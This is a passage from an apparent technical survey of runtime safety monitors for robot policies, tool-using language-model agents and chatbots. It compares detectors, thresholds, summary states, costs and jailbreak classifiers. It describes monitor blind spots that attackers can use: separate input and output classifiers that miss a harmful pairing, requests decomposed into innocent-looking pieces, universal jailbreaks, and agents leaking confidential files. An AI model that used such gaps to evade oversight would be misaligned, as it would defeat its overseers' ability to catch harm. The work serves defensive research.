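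The probe doesn't use history, since it takes only the current activations. But the monitor as a whole also has a clock, a summary state that increases by one at each step whatever the robot does, so it can give different verdicts on the same image at 4 seconds and at 14. Strictly speaking, the clock makes the monitor history-based, unless each observation arrives with a time stamp. The only history it stores is how long the run has lasted. An arm that has dropped a cup and picked it up again gets the same score as one that has simply been slow, if both reach the same activations at the same time.

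This small amount of memory may account for much of the performance. If a successful run ends when the task is complete and a failed one continues to the time limit, elapsed time alone can eventually separate them. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not report results for elapsed time alone, but another of their comparisons shows that the activations matter too. With the same clock and formula, the area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for activations from π0.5, 0.88 for those from the vision-language model underlying π0.5, and only 0.61 for those from a different video-judging model.

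In the main simulation test, the progress probe scored 0.909, and it scored 0.900 on tasks outside its training set. FAIL-Detect, which measures how unusual the current activations are compared with those in successful runs, fell from 0.904 to 0.634 on the same tasks. New tasks produce unusual activations even when the robot is doing well.

Tracking progress is less useful when the robot can finish on schedule and still do damage. When a real arm had to pour coffee beans without spilling them, the probe scored only 0.26 at telling failed moments from good ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a spill changes too small a part of the image to affect the activations much. Yet the probe scored 0.84 on the same task when they left that task out of its training. With only 20 test runs per task, neither figure is very reliable.

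### What a learned memory adds

SAFE, the detector for instruction-following robots mentioned earlier, also uses a policy's activations, but it learns from both successful and failed runs. Its recurrent version, SAFE-LSTM, updates a learned summary state at each step, while its non-recurrent version, SAFE-MLP, scores each step separately. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared both versions with the progress probe and with Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that evaluates video. They fine-tuned Robometer on the same kind of runs and gave it ten frames at a time.

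| | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Progress probe | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.923 | 0.930 | 0.909 | 0.922 |
| Failures caught by 25% of the run | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| By 50% | 37% | 8% | 19% | 34% |
| By 75% | 59% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| By the end | 72% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Average first alarm, as a fraction of the run | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The middle rows are for a false positive rate of 5%. The two SAFE versions look interchangeable in the first row because it uses only the highest score in each run, not when that score occurred. The recurrent version caught more than four times as many failures by the halfway point, although the non-recurrent one caught slightly more in the end.

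A monitor with a non-recurrent network can still use history. The network can score each step separately while the monitor adds up the scores, as Sentinel adds up distances, and the running total is then a summary state. This total starts low and takes time to grow, which would fit SAFE-MLP's late alarms, but Bhardwaj and colleagues do not specify how they combined SAFE-MLP's scores. Park and colleagues report that SAFE-MLP's training gives later steps more weight, which could also delay alarms. The table therefore compares two designs and does not isolate the effect of memory.

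Park and colleagues changed only the network, keeping the inputs and training method the same. Replacing a network that judged each step separately with a recurrent one raised balanced accuracy from 76.5% to 84.3% for the policy OpenVLA and from 74.3% to 88.8% for π0, a predecessor of π0.5. The inputs were activations averaged over short windows, so even the network without memory received some history.

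In their main comparison, however, SAFE's recurrent version did worse than its non-recurrent one, with 67.0% against 82.3% for OpenVLA on familiar tasks. This may be because SAFE's training labels mark every step of a failed run as a failure, including the early steps in which the robot is doing everything right.

Park and colleagues train their detector, Hide-and-Seek, with two weaker requirements. First, the highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a margin. Second, scores within a failed run should be higher on average after their sharpest rise than before it. If a failed run has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the sharpest rise comes at the third step, and the scores average 0.15 before that step and 0.75 from it onward. No one has to mark when the failure began. When the team instead gave every step the label of its run, balanced accuracy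 fell by about 19 percentage points for both policies. The two requirements therefore helped more than the recurrent network, which added 8 points for one policy and 15 for the other.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the time of failure, which people marked in each run. They train a recurrent detector only on the part of a failed run before this moment, so that it learns what precedes a failure rather than what follows it. On tasks outside the training set, the detector scored up to 30% higher on their measure of early detection than the best competing learned detector.

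Memory helped less in ActProbe. With mean squared disagreement between chunks as the signal, a recurrent network raised the early score from 0.643 to 0.681 on familiar tasks but lowered it from 0.705 to 0.696 on new ones. Huang and colleagues got the best results, 0.697 and 0.721, by giving the final stage both the recurrent summary and the current values. With both inputs, a sudden jump reaches the output directly and a slow drift can build up in the summary.

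### Time per check

The monitors that reuse the policy's own plans or activations are fast enough to run at every step. For comparison, the policy π0.5 takes about 77 milliseconds to produce a chunk on a high-end graphics card. The times below come from different machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Monitor | Uses | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Current activations and a clock | 0.026 ms |
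| SAFE-LSTM | Activations so far, as a summary | 0.18 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek | Activations so far, as a summary | 1 ms |
| VLA-FAIL | Smoothed disagreement and current features | 1–3 ms |
| ActProbe | Summary of disagreement and movement size | 3 ms |
| Robometer | Ten frames | 550 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Video so far | 2,343 ms |
| GPT-4o, in 2024 | Video so far | 14,000 ms |

Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, as a judge of OpenVLA's runs. Its balanced accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 84.3% for their small recurrent detector. Keeping a history takes little compute when the monitor stores a short summary of numbers that the policy has already computed, but a lot when a large model has to process the video again at each check.

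Sentinel's consistency score is an intermediate case. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed it at 0.4 milliseconds, but that apparently excludes the time to sample the extra plans it needs. With 32 samples per step, Seligmann and colleagues found it too slow to run live alongside a large policy.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A detector's score often rises during a normal run, for instance because grasping an object is harder than reaching for it. Suppose the average score in successful runs is 0.1 after 2 seconds and 0.6 after 18. A constant threshold has to be above the normal scores late in the run. If it is set at 0.75, a score of 0.5 after 2 seconds raises no alarm, even though it is five times the average at that point.

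SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and FailureSpot use a threshold that varies with time:

$$\zeta_t = \mu_t + b_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is now the average score of successful runs at time $t$ and $b_t$ is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.15, the threshold after 2 seconds is 0.25, and the early score of 0.5 triggers an alarm. To limit false alarms over the whole run, a designer can set the margin from the largest amount by which each calibration run exceeds the average curve. This is the same conformal calibration of whole runs as before, applied to a curve.

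The method works poorly when successful runs differ greatly in length. Suppose 50 successful runs last between 10 and 40 seconds, and only four last more than 35. The threshold at 36 seconds then depends on at most four runs, and there are no data after 40 seconds. A slow robot may also still be grasping an object when most runs have reached an easier stage, so the monitor compares it with the wrong part of the task. Rescaling each run to the same length would help, but a run's final length is unknown until it ends.

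Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold because the length of their drawer task varied widely. Huang and colleagues also use a constant threshold, which they compare with the highest score so far. They give the detector the elapsed time as a fraction of the time limit, which is known in advance.

The progress probe's score depends on elapsed time, so its constant threshold becomes stricter as a run continues. An alarm at $s_t > 0.25$ is the same as an alarm when the estimated remaining fraction exceeds $1.25 - t/\mu$. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, this limit reaches zero at 25 seconds. After that, almost any run still going triggers an alarm, including a slow one that is about to succeed.

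To limit missed failures as well as false alarms, Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate on failed runs too. They test a range of constant thresholds and keep those that, at a chosen confidence level, raise few enough false alarms and catch enough failures before the marked time of failure. To show with 95% confidence that a single threshold catches at least 90% of failures in time, a team needs at least 29 failed runs, even if the threshold catches every one, because a threshold that catches only 90% of failures would still catch all 29 with probability $0.9^{29} \approx 4.7\%$.

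Whenever the method found a suitable threshold, it met both targets in testing, while the other detectors met both in 57% to 71% of cases. On tasks outside the calibration set, the method met the false-alarm target in only 40% to 86% of cases, and the other detectors met it in at most 21%.

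## Language-model agents: harmless steps that add up to a leak

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file search, a code interpreter or an email client. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails the summary to someone outside the company. Each action has legitimate uses, so a monitor that judged each one alone would probably approve all three, even though together they leak confidential information.

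A robot's monitor has to infer from images or plans how the task is going. An agent's tool calls arrive as text, so a monitor can record exactly which tools the agent used and which files it opened, but it still has to decide how much of that record to keep. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, March 2026) keeps three values.

### Three values and twelve rules

SafetyDrift's summary state consists of:

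- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials);
- tool escalation, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (read-only, file writing, code execution or network);
- reversibility, whether the action can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

The first two values never fall, because once an agent has read a password, no later step can undo that. There are $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ combinations, so the state fits in 6 bits however long the run is. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each combination one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The last column of the table shows the level the same step would get if the agent had done nothing before it.

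| Step | Data | Tool | Reversible | Level | Level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the confidential file | Sensitive | Read-only | Fully | Mild | Mild |
| Save a summary | Sensitive | File writing | Fully | Mild | Safe |
| Email it outside | Sensitive | Network | No | Violated | Safe |

The state does not record the order of events. Suppose an agent emails a colleague the time of a meeting, then reads the confidential file, then permanently deletes a scratch file. Nothing has leaked, but under the published update formula, which takes reversibility from the latest step, the state is now "sensitive, network, irreversible", which is a violation under the rules. The monitor could distinguish this case from a leak with one more bit, set only when the agent uses a network tool after reading sensitive data.

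### The chance of a violation within five steps

A monitor that recognises a leak only when the email goes out is too late unless it can block the email. SafetyDrift therefore predicts violations with a Markov chain over the five levels. Unlike the filters for the landing aircraft, it has no hidden states, because the monitor treats the current level as known. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these transition probabilities from 2,375 steps in 285 training runs:

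| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

Let $v_h(i)$ be the probability that a run now at level $i$ reaches a violation within $h$ steps. It is 1 if the run has already reached one. For the other levels, $v_0(i) = 0$ and

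$$v_h(i) = \sum_j P(i,j)\, v_{h-1}(j).$$

From the mild level, the probability for one step is 0.13. For two steps, the run can stay mild and then violate, move to elevated and then violate, or violate immediately:

$$0.74 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times 0.07 + 0.13 \approx 0.24.$$

Repeating the calculation gives the longer horizons.

| Level now | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 5% | 27% |
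| Mild | 13% | 24% | 45% |
| Elevated | 7% | 14% | 30% |
| Critical | 7% | 14% | 30% |

A mild run appears to be in more danger than a critical one because the matrix pools very different tasks. Mild states occurred mostly in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in every kind of task. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate matrix to each category, higher levels carried higher risk. In communication tasks, the five-step probability was 85% from mild and 97% from elevated. In data-handling tasks it was between 56% and 67% from every level, and in system administration and debugging it stayed below 5%. The monitor therefore uses a separate matrix for each category, and someone has to specify the category for each run.

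Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from how they built the chain, in which no level ever falls, each has some chance of rising, and there is no state for a finished task. A run that goes on forever is therefore certain to reach a violation. Real runs lasted 8.3 steps on average, and 171 of the 357 ended without a violation. If a run had a 12% chance of ending before each further step, which fits that average, a critical run would have about a 34% chance of a violation.

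### A result that the task category can explain

Claude Sonnet produced the 357 runs by carrying out 40 tasks, ten in each of the four categories, in a simulated environment. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept 72 of the runs for testing, 38 with a violation and 34 without. They compared SafetyDrift with a keyword filter and with a language-model judge, Claude Haiku, which received either the current action alone or the last three actions.

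| Monitor | Violations detected | False positive rate | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% | under 0.01 ms |
| Judge, current action | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Judge, last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% | under 0.01 ms |

SafetyDrift's alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. The judge with a three-action window caught two more violations than the judge without one and raised false alarms on three more safe runs. These differences are too small to show that the window did harm, but there is no sign that it helped the judge tell unsafe runs from safe ones.

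A rule that uses only a run's category and reads none of its steps would apparently have done as well as SafetyDrift, so SafetyDrift's lead over the judges is not strong evidence that its summary is well chosen. The test set was meant to keep the proportions of the full data, so it should contain 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations. Raising an alarm on every run in these two categories, and on none in the other two, catches 36 of the 38 violations and gives 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs. These rates, 94.7% and 11.8%, are the same as SafetyDrift's.

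The transition probabilities suggest why. The monitor worked best with an alarm threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. Every data-handling state is above that range and every technical state is far below it, so the agent's behaviour does not change the verdict in those categories. In communication tasks, the agent's actions affect when the alarm comes, but all of those runs ended in violations. The experiment therefore does not show that remembering the agent's actions improved detection. A version that also used the previous level predicted the next level more accurately (81.6% against 75.3%), but its detection and false positive rates were the same.

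The comparison with the judges is also uneven. The same rules compute the monitor's state and define a violation, so the monitor uses information about the scoring that the judges did not have. The tasks also differed, since the judges had to decide whether an action was a violation and the monitor had to predict whether one was likely soon. An alarm at the confidential read is therefore correct for the monitor but arguably a mistake for a judge.

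Neither the rules nor the monitor has access to the contents of messages. A run therefore counts as a violation even if the agent removed everything confidential before sending its summary, and a judge that read the email and approved it would be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate in communication tasks, which was 100%.

The speed advantage is also smaller than the table suggests. Looking up a probability takes under 0.001 milliseconds, but the rules could classify only 85% of steps, and a language model classified the rest. If each of those classifications takes as long as a call to the judge, the average is about 88 milliseconds per step.

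### Stopping the agent or warning it

An alarm is useful only if the response to it prevents more harm than it causes. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) measured both effects for simulated household agents using *ProbGuard*, earlier known as Pro2Guard. An engineer chooses true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for too long", the last of which summarizes a little of the past. ProbGuard then learns a Markov chain over combinations of these conditions from 30 runs of each task, and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

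Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs became unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. These add up to 100%, so apparently no run did both. This lets us compare stopping runs on an alarm with stopping the same share of runs at random.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Random stopping: unsafe | Random stopping: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 25.4% | 37.1% |
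| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | – | – |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 removed 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the successful ones, so it was only a little better than chance. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt worked much better. The agent could revise its plan, for example by turning off the stove before leaving, and a false alarm did not end the task.

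The team also tested ProbGuard on simulated driving, where a stricter threshold gave earlier warnings. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned at most 15.8 seconds ahead and raised no alarms on safe runs. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but raised an alarm on every safe run.

The chain assumes that the chosen conditions contain everything relevant from the past. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note that this assumption fails if an earlier event has a delayed effect that none of the conditions records. They also used only 30 runs per task, far fewer than the 530 or more that their strongest statistical guarantee for household tasks would require.

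### When to intervene

A car needs time to brake, so its monitor has to raise the alarm well before the danger. An agent's software can hold each proposed action until the monitor approves it, so the monitor can wait until the agent tries to send the email and still prevent the leak. Waiting also lets more legitimate work go ahead, because many agents that read a confidential file never send it anywhere.

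Sun, Zhou and colleagues, in *PASTABench* (September 2026), measured whether language models choose a good moment to interrupt. Their benchmark has 1,139 simulated runs, each with two marked turns. The earliest-signal turn contains the first hint of danger, such as a tag marking a file as a critical asset. At the trigger turn, continuing would cause irreversible harm, for instance because the agent deletes files without confirmation. A perfect interruption comes at or after the earliest signal but before the trigger, and names the right type of risk.

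Even when the team gave 16 language models the full history at each turn, an average of 46.6% of their interruptions came too early, before the history contained any evidence of danger. Only 0.4% came too late. On average, 28.2% of interruptions were perfect, and GPT-4o had the highest share at 40.7%.

Certain words seem to have caused some of these early alarms. Sun and colleagues replaced terms such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones but left the events unchanged. After the change, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early interruptions shifted into the correct period, compared with only 27 of QwQ-32B's, although the two models had been early about equally often. A model that reacts to a word in the latest message behaves like a single-input monitor, whatever else is in its prompt.

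Every run in PASTABench contains a hazard, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure a monitor's false positive rate on safe runs. GPT-4o was the main annotator of the marked turns, which may have helped it get the top score, although a second model and human reviewers checked the annotations. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) trains a monitor to choose when to intervene. For each unsafe run in the training data, a language model marks the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents harm. The monitor can let the agent continue, ask the user a question or stop the action, and its reward depends on which stage the run has reached.

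Suppose the agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up a contact who turns out to work for a competitor, and then tries to email the document to that contact. At the file search, continuing earns +1, while asking or stopping earns −1. At the contact lookup, where the risk first becomes visible, asking earns +1, stopping +0.5 and continuing −1. At the email, stopping earns +1 and continuing −1. Asking also earns −1 at this step because an answer could no longer change the outcome.

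Gu and colleagues tested versions of StepSafe with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. In the table, an intervention after the harm counts as a miss.

| Monitor | Harm missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion | 21.7% | 25.2% |
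| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |

ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, which judge whole runs, missed the least harm because they raised alarms on most runs, including most safe ones. StepSafe's smaller version beat StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor, on both measures. The two large general models did even better, although neither had StepSafe's special training.

The team also examined timing on 1,260 unsafe runs in which at least one action came before the harmful one. The smaller StepSafe first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of these runs, one step earlier in 29.4%, and two or more steps earlier in 19.5%. It missed the other 21.3%. The team had also trained the monitor on its own false alarms. For each recurring kind of false alarm, the monitor wrote a rule explaining why the situation was harmless, and the team kept the rule only if it did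 not also apply to known violations. With these rules and the step annotations, interventions two or more steps early fell from 22.8% to 19.5% and the false positive rate fell by about one percentage point, but misses rose by about as much.

### Reading the agent's internal state

The monitors described so far read an agent's actions or messages. If the operator runs the model locally, a monitor can also read the model's hidden state, a set of activations like those some of the robot monitors use. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor, DART.

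DART records the hidden state $h_i$ before each new user message or tool result arrives and $h_{i+1}$ after it. It measures how far the change moves along a direction $u$ that separates harmful runs from normal ones, and adds up the results:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t} (h_{i+1} - h_i)\cdot u = (h_{t+1} - h_0)\cdot u.$$

The intermediate states cancel, so the total depends only on the starting state and the current state. DART therefore doesn't need to store the steps in between to detect danger. The agent's network has already processed the transcript, and its hidden state serves as the summary. DART keeps the individual scores only to identify which message contributed most.

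Harmless early steps can hide a later danger, as they can with the plain running total in sequential tests. In one test with Qwen3-8B, harmless steps scored about −6 on average, so the total fell steadily. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted the direction $u$ so that the average harmless step scores about zero, and removed the main ways harmless steps differ, such as which tool the agent called.

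The adjustment improved detection most when only a few steps were dangerous. In one benchmark, each run had about seven messages or tool results, two of which contained malicious instructions. Across six models, the original direction detected 7% to 40% of harmful runs, while the adjusted direction detected 60% to 85% with no false positives. In a second benchmark, where every user message advanced the harmful task, both directions detected every harmful run, and the adjusted direction had an average false positive rate of 12%.

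After an alarm, DART identifies the suspicious message and adds a reminder not to act on it. On the second benchmark, the monitor detected every harmful run, but the agent still acted on the message in 25% of them, down from 84% without the reminder. Blocking the action would be more reliable but would also end harmless tasks after a false alarm.

The same change in hidden state may mean different things in different situations. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) scores internal signs that a model is gaming its task instead of doing it. It treats the score as a description of the agent's state rather than as a probability of failure. To predict whether the next action will be risky, it combines the score with the context, including what the agent has observed and which actions are available.

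### Rereading the transcript or updating a summary

DART adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step because it reuses computations that the agent has to do anyway. A separate language model has to read the agent's transcript for itself, and the transcript grows with every step. If each step adds $k$ tokens (pieces of words) and the monitor rereads everything each time, the total after $T$ steps is

$$k + 2k + \dots + Tk = \frac{k\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

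The alternative is to keep a written summary. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the summary has 500. At each step, the monitor reads the old summary and the new step (1,500 tokens), writes a new summary (500) and reads it to judge the next action (500), for a total of 2,500. A monitor that uses a window of the last three steps reads 3,000 tokens per step once the window is full.

| Steps | Reread everything | Last three steps | Summary |
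|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 55,000 | 27,000 | 25,000 |
| 50 | 1,275,000 | 147,000 | 125,000 |
| 200 | 20,100,000 | 597,000 | 500,000 |

With these numbers, a summary saves no computation in runs of up to four steps. After 50 steps it takes a tenth as much computation as rereading the transcript, and after 200 steps a fortieth. Rereading can take less if the model stores its computations for text it has already read, but the memory this requires grows with the transcript.

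Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured the difference with a monitor called ShadowMem in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026). ShadowMem uses one small language model to update a summary of safety-related facts and to judge each proposed action from that summary. In an example much like the strategy document above, the monitor recorded that the file was confidential, then that the recipient worked for a potential competitor, and it blocked only the email.

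| Monitor | Tokens per task | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads everything, trained | 12,900 | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Summary, untrained | 7,300 | 0% | 0% |
| Summary, trained | 7,000 | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The saving was less than half because the attacks lasted only 3.4 turns on average. Verdicts based on the trained summary were also better than those based on the full transcript, perhaps because the summary left out irrelevant text. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 24 attacks and 18 harmless tasks. If so, the differences amount to about two attacks and three harmless tasks.

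Without training, the monitor with a summary blocked everything. It had to learn through training which facts would matter later. When the team rewarded each summary only for the verdict that immediately followed, successful attacks rose from 8.3% to 12.5%, because the model dropped facts that it needed several steps later. When the team penalised long summaries too heavily, successful attacks rose to 20.8%.

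A monitor can also summarize an agent's history in numbers instead of words. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small recurrent network to predict whether an agent will fail its task. The network updates a fixed-size list of numbers, so the computation per step stays constant. On four benchmarks, it ranked dangerous moments far better than older methods for monitoring event logs, but its memory accounted for little of the gain. It scored 2.4 and 0.5 percentage points higher than a network without sequential memory on two benchmarks, and 2.4 and 1.8 points lower on the other two. The team also converted what the network had learned into finite automata with an average of 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark. These kept 91% of the network's score, which suggests that a few bits of history were enough for most of these predictions. These results are for task failures,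 though, and a leak may depend on one detail from much earlier.

Operators can also use a summary that is quick to compute to decide when to call a larger model. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer. It converts all the agent's messages so far into 2,048 numbers based on which words they contain, then combines these into one risk score. Such word counts are easy to update but don't record order. If the score passes a threshold, a larger model that can read screenshots proposes the next action.

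In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the agent's environment, this reduced unsafe runs from 16% to 3% and raised task completion from 59% to 65%. Calling the large model at every step reduced unsafe runs to 2% and raised completion to 66%, but took an average of 708 calls per task instead of 6. The reported token counts, 35,000 and 300, are both about 50 per call. That seems too few to include a screenshot and a transcript, so the ratio between the counts is more informative than the totals. Contreras and colleagues created their 980 test and training runs from the same 50 basic tasks. ProjGuard may therefore have learned words typical of those tasks, although it did nearly as well on 50 tasks from another benchmark, with 4% of runs unsafe and 64% completed.

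## Chatbot conversations: judging a reply together with the exchange before it

A chatbot without tools can't email a file to anyone, so its monitor only has to judge text. AI companies use such monitors mainly to stop their models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also train the models to refuse, but some users get around this training with prompting strategies called jailbreaks. The monitor, usually a second model known as a classifier, scores the text and blocks it if the score is too high.

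### Two classifiers that read separately

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind. Its "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden types of content in ordinary language. A language model wrote training examples based on the list, and the team trained two classifiers on them. The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads only the reply and estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

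The output classifier therefore uses the earlier text of the reply but not the question before it. The team tried to make up for this by training the input classifier to block prompts that would make the reply impossible to understand on its own.

The system's best-known results come from two different versions. People spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype, and none of their reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. A more practical version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 additional refusals.

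### A harmless reply to the wrong question

Suppose a hotel's chatbot may give directions but must not reveal where guests are staying.

| Question | Reply | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the gym? | Second floor, third door on the left | Yes |
| Where is Ms Weber? | Please ask at the front desk | Yes |
| Where is Ms Weber? | Second floor, third door on the left | No |

The forbidden exchange combines the question from one allowed exchange with the reply from the other. If the chatbot has separate input and output classifiers and either can block an exchange, they cannot block the forbidden exchange without also blocking one of the allowed ones. More training would not help, just as it would not help with two traces that end in the same frame.

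Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further testing of Anthropic's system exposed weaknesses of this kind. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then, as the model writes its reply, checks each batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. The classifier reuses its stored computations for the earlier text.

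Paid testers found serious breaches less than half as often with the exchange classifier as with the old output classifier. A breach counted as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Some of the improvement may come from size, since the exchange classifier is a larger model. It also made the whole system 50% more expensive.

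### A cheap check on everything

To reduce the cost, the team added a cheaper classifier that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If the two stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange and the first passes on a fraction $f$, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2.$$

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. With $c_2 = 1$, the average compute is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, less than half of what running the second classifier on everything would take. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-stage approach to a 2001 object detector that used a low-compute test to reject most of the negative examples.

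Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads only to a second check. But a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never gets that check, so the team set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

In this design, the first stage accounts for 77% of the computation, so any further large saving had to come from there. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which, like the robots' progress probe, applies a simple formula to the activations of the model it monitors. As with DART, these activations already summarise the conversation, so the probe adds almost no computation. The team estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

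The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. With $c_1$ close to zero, the formula gives an average compute of 0.055, about an eighth of the previous 0.43, which matches the reported reduction. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they detect more attacks than either does alone.

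The team averaged the probe's scores over a 16-token window in training so that a single odd token would not cause an alarm. In use, the system keeps an exponential moving average, as VLA-FAIL does.

As with SAFE's robot monitor, each training label covers the whole sequence, including any harmless beginning. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards 50%. The team instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe could score the beginning low without a large penalty.

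### What the team measured in use and in tests

| System | Relative compute | Test attempts | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

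The breaches come from tests in which people tried to defeat the system for a reward, while the refusal rates come from real traffic. For the final system, the team used a one-month shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, in which the system scored real traffic but its verdicts did not affect users.

The numbers of breaches are small, and if the first two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about a quarter of the time. Combining the three systems that read both sides of the conversation gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers, and chance would produce a gap like that less than 5% of the time. But the team also changed the underlying models, some of the test questions and the rewards between rounds, so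 the gap is not purely an effect of context.

No tester in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak (one that works on all the test questions) for either of the last two systems. Experts outside the programme did find some for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The final system is the cheapest, at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4 according to Anthropic, but it refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when compared with the team's rebuilt version of the separate classifiers, which had a rate of 0.073%.

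A refusal rate of 0.05% means the system refused one query in 2,000. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than this, and it could be lower, since some of the refused queries may have been harmful. The deployment could not measure the false negative rate, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

### Requests that are acceptable one at a time

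Reading the whole exchange does not help if each exchange is acceptable and only the series is harmful. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a dataset to study this problem. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 in biology, plus some in cybersecurity, that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models usually get wrong. They then had a model split these questions into smaller, innocent-looking requests. For comparison, they did the same with questions that models readily answer.

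Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, could hardly distinguish the two kinds of request when judging them one at a time. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and rose to 0.76 after training on similar examples.

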